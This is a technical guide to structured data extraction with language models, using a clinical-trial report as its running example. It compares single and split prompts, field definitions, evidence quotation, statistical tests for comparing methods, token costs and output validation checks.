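Separate prompts also made the two Qwen models more likely to put evidence in the wrong category. These mistakes accounted for about 18% of their errors with separate prompts and 6–7% with a single prompt. When a prompt covers only equipment, the model can't assign a sentence about the workspace to a different category.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did far worse with separate prompts, with a looser score of 7.1 compared with 51.3 for the single prompt. Across all its runs, 87% of its errors with separate prompts were text that didn't appear in the report. One likely reason is that many categories are usually absent. Only 6% of the reports mention management failings, so a prompt about those alone should nearly always get the answer "none", and a weak model may make something up instead. Asking separately for the placebo group's enrolment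 date carries the same risk.

*Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* describes the problem in a task very close to the trial example. The medical researchers first used one prompt per value to extract data from five reports on lung cancer trials. These prompts gave the model little context and could not handle trials with different numbers of treatment groups. The researchers switched to larger prompts, each covering a category of data, and found them much more effective.

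### Splitting off the sources, or part of the schema

*RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper on chemical regulation, tests two easily confused ways of dividing the extraction. It uses GPT-4o to extract 46 regulations from 20 US state documents. Each document has six fields of its own, such as title and date, and each regulation has eight, such as the products it covers. Every value also needs a supporting passage from the text.

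The baseline extracts everything in one prompt. Sequential extraction also keeps all the fields together, but it extracts the values first and the supporting passages in a second prompt. Separated prompting divides the schema, with one call for the document's fields and another for the regulations.

| Method | Valid outputs | Regulations found (recall) | Regulation F1 | Value score | Passage score |
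|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 19 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Values first, then passages | 18 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Document and regulation fields separate | 16 of 20 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Sequential extraction found more of the regulations, but the joint prompt scored higher on the values of the regulations it found. This isn't quite a trade-off, because finding additional, harder regulations can lower a method's average value score. By a rough estimate (recall multiplied by the value score), the joint prompt got 59% of all regulation values right, sequential extraction 61% and the separated schema 68%.

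The scores also leave out documents with invalid output. If those count as zero, the figures become 56%, 55% and 55%, and the differences nearly disappear. A builder who can enforce the schema or repeat failed calls might therefore gain from separating the document's fields from the regulations, though 20 documents are too few to be confident of this. Splitting the document fields further, into one prompt each, had no clear overall benefit. Circi and colleagues conclude that most fields need more context than a single-field prompt gives.

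### Which fields to keep together

The table sets the main comparisons side by side. Scores are F1 unless the table says otherwise.

| Comparison | Together | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Tuples about methods, by paper (Tan and colleagues) | 38.1 | 48.3 |
| Single facts about the study, by paper (Tan and colleagues) | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Names in three datasets, by type (Li and colleagues) | 42.9 | 65.4 |
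| Sentences from two accounts, by type, Qwen3 8B (*Overlap, Unique and Conflict*) | 35.1 | 47.9 |
| The same task, Gemma 4 31B | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Amounts on receipts, by field, Llama 3.2 11B (Loem and Hosaka) | 71% of receipts right | 40% of receipts right |
| Causes of accidents, by category, Qwen3.5 27B, exact quotations (Nguyen and colleagues) | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| Regulations, by level of the schema (Circi and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.93 |

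These results support a working rule that fields should be extracted together if one identifies or constrains another, and separately if a reader could find them independently. A group name identifies which record a sample size belongs to. A subtotal constrains the tax, and a field for the end of follow-up constrains the enrolment date by ruling out a wrong candidate. R² detects only numerical constraints like those on receipts, so it would not show the link between a group's name and its size, although the size is meaningless without the name.

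The rule has an exception. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, a joint prompt left Gemma's performance about the same and made Qwen's much worse. It should have helped, because the categories constrain each other: a sentence that has a counterpart in the other account can't be unique. A weak model, or one with a long list to write, may lose more from the amount of work than it gains from the extra context. In that case, it makes more sense to divide by document or record first, because each call can still handle all the related fields.

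Under this rule, it is better to extract all five fields from the trial report in one call. If the database also needed the trial's funder and the journal, a second call could extract those without any information about the patient groups. If the report described 500 groups, one call could list them and later calls could each extract all five fields for 20 groups. None of these studies tested dividing the work by record, so this last suggestion is based on the evidence about long lists.

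When a builder has to extract fields that depend on each other separately, the calls can run in sequence, as in least-to-most prompting. For example, the call for sample sizes then receives the list of groups in the report's order. Running the calls in sequence takes longer, and any mistake in the list carries over to every later call.

### Merging the partial results

The results of the separate calls have to be merged, which a program can do safely if every call labels its values with identifiers from the first call's list, such as g1, g2 and g3 for the three groups. Merging by position is error-prone, because a call that skips a group shifts all the later values up by one. Merging by name fails when one call writes "high-dose group" and another writes "high dose arm".

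With identifiers, the core of the program is short:

```python
merged = {group_id: {} for group_id in group_ids}
conflicts = []

for part in partial_results:
    record = merged[part["group_id"]]
    for field, value in part.items():
        if value is None:
            continue
        if field in record and record[field] != value:
            conflicts.append((part["group_id"], field, record[field], value))
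        else:
            record[field] = value
```

This version ignores nulls, which is right when each call sees only part of a report, because null then means only that the value isn't in that part. If a call has read the whole report, null means the report doesn't give the value, so a date from another call conflicts with it. A program that ignored the null could put the end-of-follow-up date in the placebo record without any warning.

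Duplicates are most common when the parts of a document overlap. *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) describes a system that cuts long documents into parts of at most 8,000 characters, preferably at section headings, with 500 characters of overlap so that a fact at the boundary keeps its context. Because the model can extract anything in the overlap twice, the system removes duplicates. It therefore also links the remaining records within and between sources and notes where each one came from. Two records are duplicates only if they refer to the same thing, and matching values don't prove that, because two different groups can each have 128 patients.

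Separate calls can assign the same item to different fields. When extracting from a football report, GPT-3.5 listed Uzbekistan as a location in one call and as an organisation in another. To resolve such conflicts, Li and colleagues gave the model the paragraph and both answers and asked it to choose. This raised partial-match F1 by 2.1 points on the news articles, 1.1 on the biomedical abstracts and 5.6 on the polymer papers.

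They also trained a small model on GPT-3.5's own answers, choosing at random wherever two answers conflicted. This raised F1 more, by 21.6 points on the polymer papers. F1 also rose by 7.7 points on the dataset with only one type of name. Conflicts between types can't occur there, so much of the benefit probably came from smoothing out random mistakes.

Another option is to merge answers along the way. In the refine approach, one call reads the first part of a document, and each later call receives the answer so far together with the next part. In map-reduce, separate calls read the parts and a last step combines their answers. *Extract Information from Hybrid Long Documents Leveraging LLMs* (2024) tested both with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on long documents that mix text and tables. Refine was more accurate at every margin of error that the scoring allowed for extracted numbers. A later call could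 use the running answer to work out that "the same year" means 2021. But each call could also overwrite a correct value, so builders who use refine should keep earlier versions of the answer.

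## Simplifying the request and spelling out the steps

A developer can improve a one-step prompt without adding model calls. The prompt can ask the model to do less, for example by leaving unit conversions to a program. It can also explain the task more fully, with definitions, worked examples and numbered steps. These approaches seem to conflict, because explanations make a prompt longer, and accuracy tends to fall as a prompt includes more requirements.

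### The trial prompt before and after

The original prompt for the trial report describes all five fields in one sentence:

> Give each record exactly these fields, in this order: group_name (string), sample_size (integer), mean_age (number, in years), country_code (two-letter ISO code), enrolment_date (the day enrolment opened, as YYYY-MM-DD).

The new version leaves the JSON syntax, the "groups" key and the value types to schema mode:

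> Extract the patient groups from the report below, in the order the report introduces them. A patient group is a set of patients who received the same treatment. The trial as a whole is not a group.
>
> For each group, work in this order:
> 1. Find the hospital that recruited the group.
> 2. Copy the passages that give the group's values.
> 3. If a passage does not name the group, note how you matched its values to the group.
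> 4. Fill in the remaining fields.
>
> Give the fields in this order:
> - group_name: the group's name in the report, such as "high-dose".
> - evidence: the passages from step 2, word for word.
> - matching: the note from step 3.
> - sample_size: the number of patients in this group, not in the whole trial.
> - mean_age: the number printed in the report. Do not convert it.
> - age_unit: "years" or "months", whichever the report uses for this group.
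> - country: the hospital's country.
> - enrolment_opened: the day, month and year the hospital opened enrolment. Do not use the end of follow-up.
>
> Write null for any value the report does not give.
>
> Here is an example from another report: "The clinics in Oslo, Norway, and Turin, Italy, recruited the drug and control groups respectively. They enrolled 40 and 38 patients." For the control group, matching is "Control comes second, so Turin and 38", sample_size is 38, country is "Italy", and mean_age, age_unit and enrolment_opened are null.

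The placebo record should then look like this:

```json
{
  "group_name": "placebo",
  "evidence": [
    "The hospital in Graz, Austria, recruited the placebo group",
    "The three groups had 162, 128 and 122 patients respectively.",
    "The Graz hospital recorded ages in months, and the mean there was 78."
  ],
  "matching": "Placebo is the third group, so 122. Graz recruited it, so 78 months.",
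  "sample_size": 122,
  "mean_age": 78,
  "age_unit": "months",
  "country": "Austria",
  "enrolment_opened": null
}
```

A program divides 78 by 12, replaces Austria with AT, rewrites the dates and deletes the evidence and matching fields. The model still has to work out the year in "14 June of the same year", because that requires reading the text.

The new prompt is more than three times as long as the old one, and each record has eight fields instead of five. But the model no longer has to convert units or codes, and it writes down how it matched the values before it gives a sample size. The matching field is probably unnecessary for a model that reasons in thinking mode first. Nobody has tested this rewrite, but several studies have tested its parts.

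### Asking for less

The first fields to remove are unneeded ones and those a program can derive, such as the trial's total. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o mini lost accuracy as the schema gained fields beyond the reasoning and the answer.

Asking the model to copy each number with its unit, rather than convert it, also simplifies the request and avoids conversion errors. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026) extracted the layer-by-layer designs of lasers from 42 papers. One output gave layer widths of 0.38 and 1.3 instead of 3.8 and 13.0, probably because the model confused nanometres with ångströms, which are ten times smaller.

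A field can also offer too many options. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano on 17 questions about each hospital discharge summary, such as whether the patient had been in shock. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin compared three prompts with the same schema: one in continuous prose, one that asked for quoted evidence first, and one set out as a questionnaire.

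Most disagreements between the prompts were over whether a summary ruled something out or just didn't mention it. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", disagreements on 6,500 summaries fell 68.6%, from 24,523 to 7,688. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the small model and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the large one.

Murin merged the options after the models had answered, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with only two options. It also had no human answer key, so it can't show which of the three prompts is most accurate. But if a database doesn't need a distinction, leaving it out removes a decision that depends heavily on wording. The trial schema already does this by using null for every missing value.

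Flattening a schema is riskier, because it can break up the records. This version of the trial output has less nesting than the original:

```json
{"group_name": ["high-dose", "low-dose", "placebo"],
 "sample_size": [162, 128, 122],
 "mean_age": [7.2, 6.9, 78]}
```

When the output uses parallel lists and the model leaves out one number, every later value in that list moves to the wrong group. Fang and colleagues compared parallel lists with a layout that has one object per laser layer. Under the same scoring, the separate objects averaged 1.8 F1 points higher across 12 models.

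For deeper hierarchies, Zhang and colleagues had models write each record with its full place in the hierarchy, so that a program can do the nesting. When they also sorted the input records, every output in their main tests was correct. They gave the models complete records, so it isn't clear how much these changes would help when a model has to find the values in a text.

Builders can also simplify the source. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 1,298 questions about JSON data from services such as hotel booking and company filings. For some of the models, they also cut each input down to the parts that mattered for the answer, which raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model.

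The gain from simplifying the inputs is an upper bound, because the parts to keep were chosen using the code that had produced the correct answer. A real system wouldn't know which parts were safe to remove. The inputs also became about 12 times shorter, so the gain may have little to do with simpler structure. In the full data, accuracy had no clear link with how deeply the answer was nested.

### Definitions and examples

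Donohue and Lamb (2025), in *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States (2000–2025)*, found a huge gain from explaining the fields. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to extract facts such as the state, season and seeding material from reports on cloud seeding, a way of trying to make clouds produce more rain or snow. They compared three prompts on 50 reports:

| Prompt | Contents | Values right |
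|---|---|---|
| Concise | Short instructions without guidance on each field | 44.0% |
| Detailed | Guidance and worked examples for each field | 93.7% |
| Step-by-step | Guidance for each field and examples of the reasoning | 95.0% |

The concise prompt did badly mainly because the model left values out. The detailed prompt achieved nearly all of the gain without explicit reasoning steps, although Donohue and Lamb conclude that such steps can substantially improve extraction. The percentages are consistent with a total of 300 values, six per report, so the step-by-step prompt got only four more values right than the detailed one. Because o4-mini is a reasoning model, it may have reasoned through the task even without explicit steps. The scores of five OpenAI models given the step-by-step prompt differed by less than five points, a tenth of the gap between the concise and detailed prompts.

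In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a prompt separately. They had GPT-3.5 extract eight fields from 150 reports of problems with Amazon's cloud services. All six prompts described the task and the JSON format, and five added something more.

| Added to the prompt | Service name | Location | Symptom category | Average of eight fields |
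|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0 | 38.0 | 9.8 | 60.2 |
| Steps | 83.3 | 57.3 | 9.3 | 71.7 |
| Definitions of symptom categories | 60.7 | 44.7 | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| Two examples | 100.0 | 83.3 | 50.2 | 84.7 |
| Steps and definitions | 86.0 | 48.0 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Steps, definitions and examples | 100.0 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 90.7 |

(The published averages are 10 to 12 points lower because they count one of the eight scores as a fraction, such as 0.84 instead of 84.)

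Each addition corrected different errors. Definitions raised the score for symptom categories from about 10 to 90 but did much less for the other fields. Steps helped with service names but not with symptom categories, although the steps in the printed template list the category names. Examples helped most overall. They more than doubled the score for locations, probably by showing which name to use. The sample report has "Ireland" in its title and "EU-WEST-1" in its text, and the example answer is "Ireland".

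Examples can also mislead a model. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on locations from 83% to 99% but lowered it on the category of service from 90% to 68%.

Field definitions don't help every model either. Fang and colleagues compared a conventional prompt with one whose schema described each field. Average F1 rose from 64.7 to 70.4 with the descriptions, and GLM-4.6 gained 24.1 points, but GPT-5-chat lost 9.8 and DeepSeek-chat lost 6.9. The conventional prompt also differed in using parallel lists, so about 1.8 points of the average gain may come from the layout. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra text interfered with stronger models' reasoning. However, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored highest with the conventional prompt, gained 10.4 points.

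*LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) reports that definitions improved the extraction of names and relations in every model tested. Ma, Cao and colleagues found no such benefit in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023). They gave ChatGPT six levels of instruction, from none to a long version with definitions and a strict output format. F1 for finding names stayed between 56.8 and 58.3, and on three other extraction tasks F1 was not significantly related to the complexity of the instructions.

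However, every prompt also contained worked examples, chosen for their similarity to the input sentence, and these had probably already shown the model what to do. The choice of examples did matter, since similar ones gave an F1 of 57.6 for names, compared with 53.2 for random ones.

The quality of the guidance matters too, and models aren't yet as good as experts at writing it. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models each write three prompts for extracting measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Each model then merged its three prompts into a master prompt. Across five runs on each of eight papers, every model did worse with its own master prompt than with an expert's.

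GPT-5.5 did best, but its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 32.5 points after skipping the background searches it was supposed to do before writing its prompt. The largest average loss, 27.5 points, was on the measurement method, where the expert's instructions were more explicit. Master prompts that covered more of the expert's points didn't reliably produce more accurate results, so a prompt can look complete and still lack the rule that matters.

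Automatic rewriting has produced better results as part of a larger system. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites schemas for language models, and reports that it improved accuracy on web pages by up to 64.7%. But the system also checks its outputs and retries, so that figure doesn't show how much the rewriting contributes.

### When numbered steps help

Steps are most useful for values the model has to work out. In the tests by Kate and colleagues, instructions to reason step by step generally helped with questions that required filtering or combining entries. On questions that only required finding a stated value, 14 of the 15 models did better without these instructions. The steps in the new trial prompt therefore focus on matching values to groups.

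Adding reasoning to the worked examples can lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues inserted model-written explanations, F1 fell from 54.0 to 36.6 for names and from 57.3 to 22.0 for relations. They suspect that some explanations were poor and that the extra length left room for fewer examples. They also explained only the examples that had something to extract, which may have biased the model towards extracting something.

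### Evidence and field order

Asking a model for evidence improves its accuracy on some documents. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on five classification datasets. On two medical datasets, requiring evidence raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points and Gemini's by 6.4 and 3.2. On the other three, the effect was small and sometimes negative.

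The same experiment gives little support to the usual advice to put reasoning before the answer. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it chose a label before explaining it, and the order made no significant difference to Gemini's results. But justifying a label is different from calculating a result, and GPT-4o did far worse on Fan's hard maths problems when the schema had no reasoning field.

A program can check that quoted evidence is genuine. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tool that questions students about their essays and drops any excerpt that isn't in the essay word for word. The excerpt fields can be null, so the model doesn't have to invent a quotation. But a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the extracted value is right. The sentence containing 162, 128 and 122 would pass the check even if the model swapped the sample sizes, so the trial prompt also asks for a note on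 how the model matched them.

Builders who rely on field order need to check it in the raw output. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on legal documents and required them to label 17 statements in a specified order. GPT-5.6-Terra gave valid labels but sorted the statements alphabetically in all 180 of its responses. The same sorting in the trial output would put the age unit, country and enrolment date before the evidence. An ordinary validator wouldn't report the problem, because JSON objects are unordered.

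*Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) describes an old decoding library that also sorted fields alphabetically. The workaround was to name the fields "1_reasoning" and "2_answer". With ten or more fields, the numbers need leading zeros, because "10" sorts before "2".

### A reminder at the end

Repeating the format instruction takes almost no effort, but it probably helps less than Mittal's main result suggests. Compliance was 90–100% with the instruction at the top of the prompt and a reminder at the end, compared with 67–88% when the instruction was part of a longer request.

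The reminder version also dropped the original writing task. For example, the model only had to answer a trivia question in capitals, instead of writing an article in capitals and then answering the question. Answers to the trivia prompts averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. Compliance was higher than on the writing task alone, so the reminder prompts may simply have been easier.

Mittal ran a more controlled comparison on prompts with up to five formatting instructions, adding or removing only the final reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that met every instruction by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With only ten prompts per condition, the results varied widely, and in some conditions compliance was lower with the reminder by 20 points or more.

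### How a longer prompt can ask for less

A prompt's length is a poor measure of how much work it requires. "Two-letter ISO code" is only three words, but it adds a conversion to every record. "Do not use the end of follow-up" is longer, but it rules out a mistake without adding anything to the output. The experiments in which accuracy fell as prompts grew mostly added requirements for the output, whereas most of the text added to the cloud-seeding and cloud-incident prompts explained what the existing fields meant.

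A builder should cut any sentence in a prompt that asks for work a program could do, and keep any that answers a question a careful person new to the task might ask. The losses that Fang and colleagues found in two models are a reason to try a shorter version of the prompt as well.

An earlier Anthropic guide, *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance*, warned that Claude can miss things when a single prompt covers everything, but it recommended separate prompts for tasks with several distinct steps that each need in-depth thought. The trial report hardly qualifies, because matching the values takes thought but writing the JSON doesn't.

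That guide's address now leads to Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, which recommends putting instructions, context and input in separate tags to reduce misinterpretation. In the trial prompt, tags around the report and the example would make the clinics in Oslo and Turin less likely to end up in the database.

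## Testing whether a split pays, and checking what it returns

The results of splitting depend so heavily on the model, the schema and the documents that builders have to test it on their own material:

1. Draw a random sample of the documents the system will process. Use some to adjust the prompts and keep the rest for the final comparison.
2. Write an answer key, noting the passage that supports each value.
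3. Run the one-step prompt and each candidate split on the same documents with the same model, close together in time, because a hosted model's accuracy can change between runs, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in *Capacity, Not Format*.
4. Score schema compliance and value accuracy separately.
5. Count the values that only one method got right, and test whether the difference could be chance.
6. Weigh any gain against the extra cost.

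Even careful people make mistakes in answer keys. For LitXBench, Chong and Colindres had a single annotator extract the values, then had Claude look for mistakes, using an estimated 1.1 billion tokens. This and other checks by models found dozens of errors that people had missed after reading each paper several times.

To compare the two methods, a builder needs to label only the values on which they disagree. If both methods return 128, they are either both right or both wrong, so that value doesn't affect which one scores higher. Measuring each method's accuracy requires a full answer key.

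### McNemar's test

Suppose the test covers 200 values, with these results:

| | One-step prompt right | One-step prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split right | 154 | 18 |
| Split wrong | 6 | 22 |

The one-step prompt gets 160 values right (80%) and the split gets 172 (86%). McNemar's test ignores the 176 values on which the methods are both right or both wrong, and looks only at the other 24. If splitting made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to favour either method, like a coin toss. With b = 18 and c = 6, the test statistic is

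χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 12² / 24 = 6.0,

which gives p ≈ 0.014. This formula is an approximation, and with so few disagreements it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The chance that 24 tosses split 18 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.023. The gain is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points.

A test that treated the two sets of 200 values as separate samples would give p ≈ 0.11, because it doesn't account for both methods having worked on the same values. A paired test still needs enough values on which the methods disagree. With only five, even a 5–0 result gives p = 0.06. A builder who tries several splits should choose the best one on the development documents and test only that one on the rest, because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive.

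Two prompts can also be equally accurate but give many different answers. Fan found that, of 500 very hard maths problems, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 41 only in free form and 40 only in JSON. Running the one-step prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance alone.

### Values from the same document

McNemar's test assumes that the disagreements are independent, but values from the same document often go wrong together. If a model misreads "respectively" in the trial report, it can get all three sample sizes wrong, and the test counts one mistake as three.

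Suppose the 200 values come from 20 reports, with ten values in each. The split's 18 gains all come from three reports where the one-step prompt confused the patient groups, with six gains in each. Its six losses come from six other reports, with one loss in each. The split therefore did better on three reports and worse on six, which is not convincing evidence that it helps.

A sign-flip test takes this into account by treating each report as a unit:

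1. For each report, subtract the number of values the one-step prompt got right from the number the split got right. Here the differences are +6 three times, −1 six times and 0 eleven times, which add up to 12.
2. If splitting made no difference, each report's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Try every combination of signs for the nine reports that differ, which makes 2⁹ = 512.
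3. Count the combinations with a total of at least 12 in either direction. There are 134, so p = 134/512 = 0.26.

The same 18 gains and six losses gave p = 0.023 when the test treated them as independent. With more documents, a program can try 10,000 random combinations instead of every combination. To get a confidence interval, it can repeatedly resample whole documents, rather than single values, and recalculate the gain each time.

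Allowing for related results also made a large difference in Fan's study. Grouping results from the same model and benchmark raised the p-value for the finding that a format's effect depends on the model's capacity from 0.000004 to 0.004.

It is therefore better to label a few values in many documents than many values in a few. If n values come from documents with m values each, and results within a document have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

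n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent values. With ρ = 0.2, 200 values from 20 documents are worth about 71 independent ones, while 200 values from 100 documents are worth about 167.

### Controls that isolate the cause

A significant gain doesn't show why the split helped, and there may be a cheaper way to get the same benefit. Each of these controls tests one explanation:

| Control | How to read it |
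|---|---|
| Free-form output, scored against the same key | If it is no more accurate than the JSON, the format isn't causing the errors |
| A prose prompt that asks for as much detail as the JSON prompt | If it does as badly as the JSON, the extra work is the likely cause |
| The one-step prompt with a larger token limit | If accuracy recovers, the model was running out of space |
| Both methods with thinking on and off | If the split helps only with thinking off, turning thinking on may be enough |
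| One call with the same total token budget as the split | If it matches the split, the benefit came from the extra tokens, not from dividing the task |

The last control is to give the single call the same token budget as the pipeline, including any thinking tokens. If a two-step pipeline writes 180 tokens of notes and 200 of JSON, the single call should also have 380 tokens and permission to write notes before the JSON. A model may not use its full budget, so the builder should also compare how many tokens each method wrote.

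Some models can't be tested with thinking off. According to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026), that model's reasoning can't be switched off and defaults to medium effort. A builder can compare low and medium effort instead.

Comparing two complete systems is a poor substitute for these controls. On the LitXBench papers, an existing extraction pipeline using GPT-5.2 cost $19.40 and reached an F1 of 0.43. Chong and Colindres got 0.73 for $4.99 by calling the same model directly. But the pipeline also identified materials by their composition, so it could merge two alloys with the same ingredients but different heat treatments. So its low score doesn't show that several calls are worse than one.

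A test can compare different models by accident. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its largest generally available model, warns that a less capable model will answer many biology queries. Developers who use the API have to configure this fallback themselves. An asthma report may not trigger it, but anyone testing on medical papers should record which model answered each call.

### What the alternatives cost

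Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, 80 times as much. The table applies these prices to the trial report and gives costs per 1,000 reports. The token counts are estimates based on an assumed length of about 700 tokens for the one-page report, and they exclude thinking and any instructions that schema mode adds.

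| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Writing time, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prompt | 1 | 850 | 200 | $0.19 | $14.80 | 1.9 s |
| One-step prompt with evidence fields | 1 | 1,200 | 500 | $0.37 | $29.60 | 4.9 s |
| Notes, then a program | 1 | 850 | 180 | $0.18 | $14.00 | 1.7 s |
| Notes, then a formatting call | 2 | 1,150 | 380 | $0.31 | $24.40 | 3.7 s |
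| Notes, clean-up, formatting | 3 | 1,330 | 530 | $0.40 | $31.84 | 5.1 s |
| One call per field, in parallel | 5 | 4,000 | 400 | $0.60 | $48.00 | 0.8 s |
| List of groups, then one call per group in parallel | 4 | 3,300 | 240 | $0.45 | $36.00 | 1.0 s |

The writing times assume a speed of 103 tokens per second, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of independent measurements. They exclude the wait before each answer begins, which can be much longer. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 232 seconds at maximum effort, so two calls in sequence would take nearly eight minutes. A one-page extraction shouldn't need that much effort.

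Thinking can also cost more than everything else in the call. If the model thinks for 500 tokens in each call, Fable's price per 1,000 reports rises to $34.80 for the one-step prompt, $64.40 for notes and a formatting call, and $148 for five calls, one per field. On Haiku, the five calls would cost $1.85. A builder considering a split on a large model should therefore also test it on a small one.

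The effort setting can matter more than the number of calls. When Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for a drawing in code, the request took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents at low effort, but took over five minutes and cost 3.4 cents at maximum effort.

With long documents, most of the cost comes from sending the same text repeatedly, and caching can remove most of it. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF is about 125,000 tokens. Sending it to Fable in five separate calls would cost $5.00 in input tokens. If the first call caches the paper and the other four reuse it, the cost falls to $1.35, compared with $1.00 for a single call.

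Dividing a long document can save money. Haiku's prices rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so the input for the whole paper costs 6.25 cents in one call but 1.25 cents in total when split into two halves. Anthropic also halves its token prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer.

### Checks a program can run

Some wrong outputs will get through whichever method a builder chooses. The checks below detect different errors, and each misses some of those in the trial example.

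| Check | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and schema validation | Broken JSON, missing fields, wrong types | A wrong value of the right type, such as 412 for a group's sample size |
| Matching quotations against the report | Invented passages, and numbers that aren't in the quoted passages | A number from the right sentence attached to the wrong group |
| Arithmetic | A missing group, or group sizes that don't add up to 412 | Swapped sample sizes |
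| Range | A mean age of 78 years in a trial with children | A plausible error, such as 6.9 years instead of 7.2 |
| Review by a second model | Some misreadings that no rule covers | Misreadings that both models share, and errors in the report itself |

The arithmetic check needs the trial's total, which may be worth extracting for this purpose even though the database doesn't store it. A value that fails a range or arithmetic check isn't necessarily the model's mistake, since papers sometimes print totals that don't add up. The program should therefore flag the value instead of changing it.

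For quotations, a program can check that each passage appears in the report and that each copied number appears in one of the passages. This version works on the output of the longer trial prompt, before any unit conversion:

```python
import re

def tidy(text):
    return " ".join(text.split())

def numbers(text):
    return {float(n) for n in re.findall(r"\d+(?:\.\d+)?", text)}

flags = []
for record in output["groups"]:
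    for passage in record["evidence"]:
        if tidy(passage) not in tidy(report):
            flags.append((record["group_name"], "passage not in report"))
    quoted = numbers(" ".join(record["evidence"]))
    for field in ("sample_size", "mean_age"):
        if record[field] is not None and record[field] not in quoted:
            flags.append((record["group_name"], field + " not in evidence"))
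```

The match must be exact except for spacing and line breaks. A 95% similarity threshold would accept a long quotation in which the model had changed 122 to 112.

### Preventing parse failures and retrying

Small changes to a prompt can prevent many parse failures. In *LLMSR@XLLM25*, Li, Wan and Sui (2025) had Llama 3 8B break logic problems into their conditions and match each step of the reasoning to its evidence. On their development set, 16% of the outputs did not parse because of faults such as extra quotation marks, missing commas and unclosed brackets. The team put every example answer in a JSON code fence and told the model to return only valid JSON, which cut the rate to 2%. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which helped more. A script corrected or flagged the remaining failures.

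Valid JSON didn't make the content reliable. On the final test, F1 was 75% for the conditions but only 20% for statements paired with the right evidence. The model still invented evidence and mishandled negation.

When an output fails a check, the program can send the error back to the model and ask for a correction. For the first of the two faulty trial outputs scored earlier, the message might be:

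> groups.0.mean_age must be a number, not the string "7.2". groups.1.country_code is missing. Correct these errors and leave every other value unchanged.

Even if the model does exactly this, the sample sizes stay swapped. A retry can also make an output worse. If the schema requires a date that the report doesn't give, repeated error messages make the model more likely to invent one. The program should therefore compare the attempts and flag any change that isn't needed to fix the reported error.

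In LitXBench, Chong and Colindres checked subject-matter rules as well as the schema. For example, the ingredients of an alloy had to add up to 100%, and every melting step had to lead to a casting step. Models writing JSON needed 2.0 to 3.6 attempts on average to pass these checks. At the high end, that could more than triple the cost of an extraction. Outputs that passed every rule still contained many errors. A builder should limit the number of retries and pass persistent failures to a person.

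### A second model as reviewer

*Auto Review* (Qamar, Raghuvanshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer for a company whose AI phones health insurers to ask about patients' cover. The first model extracts values during the call, and about 10–13% of the names, reference numbers and group numbers it records are wrong. The reviewer, a second model, reads the transcript afterwards and either approves each value or sends it to a person.

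The team compared two kinds of review on 2,260 calls. In verification, the reviewer sees the extracted value and judges whether it is right. In re-extraction, the reviewer extracts the value again without seeing the first answer, and a program approves the value only if the two answers match. The ranges in the table cover the three fields. The last two columns are estimates that combine the published scores with the first model's error rates.

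| Reviewer | Right values approved | Approved values that are wrong | Errors caught | Values sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, re-extraction | 30–46% | 0.6–2.4% | 91–98% | 58–74% |
| Gemini 1.5, verification | 67–85% | 2.0–5.0% | 68–87% | 21–39% |
| GPT-3.5 trained for verification, with corrected transcripts | 99–100% | 4.4–8.1% | 28–58% | 3–8% |

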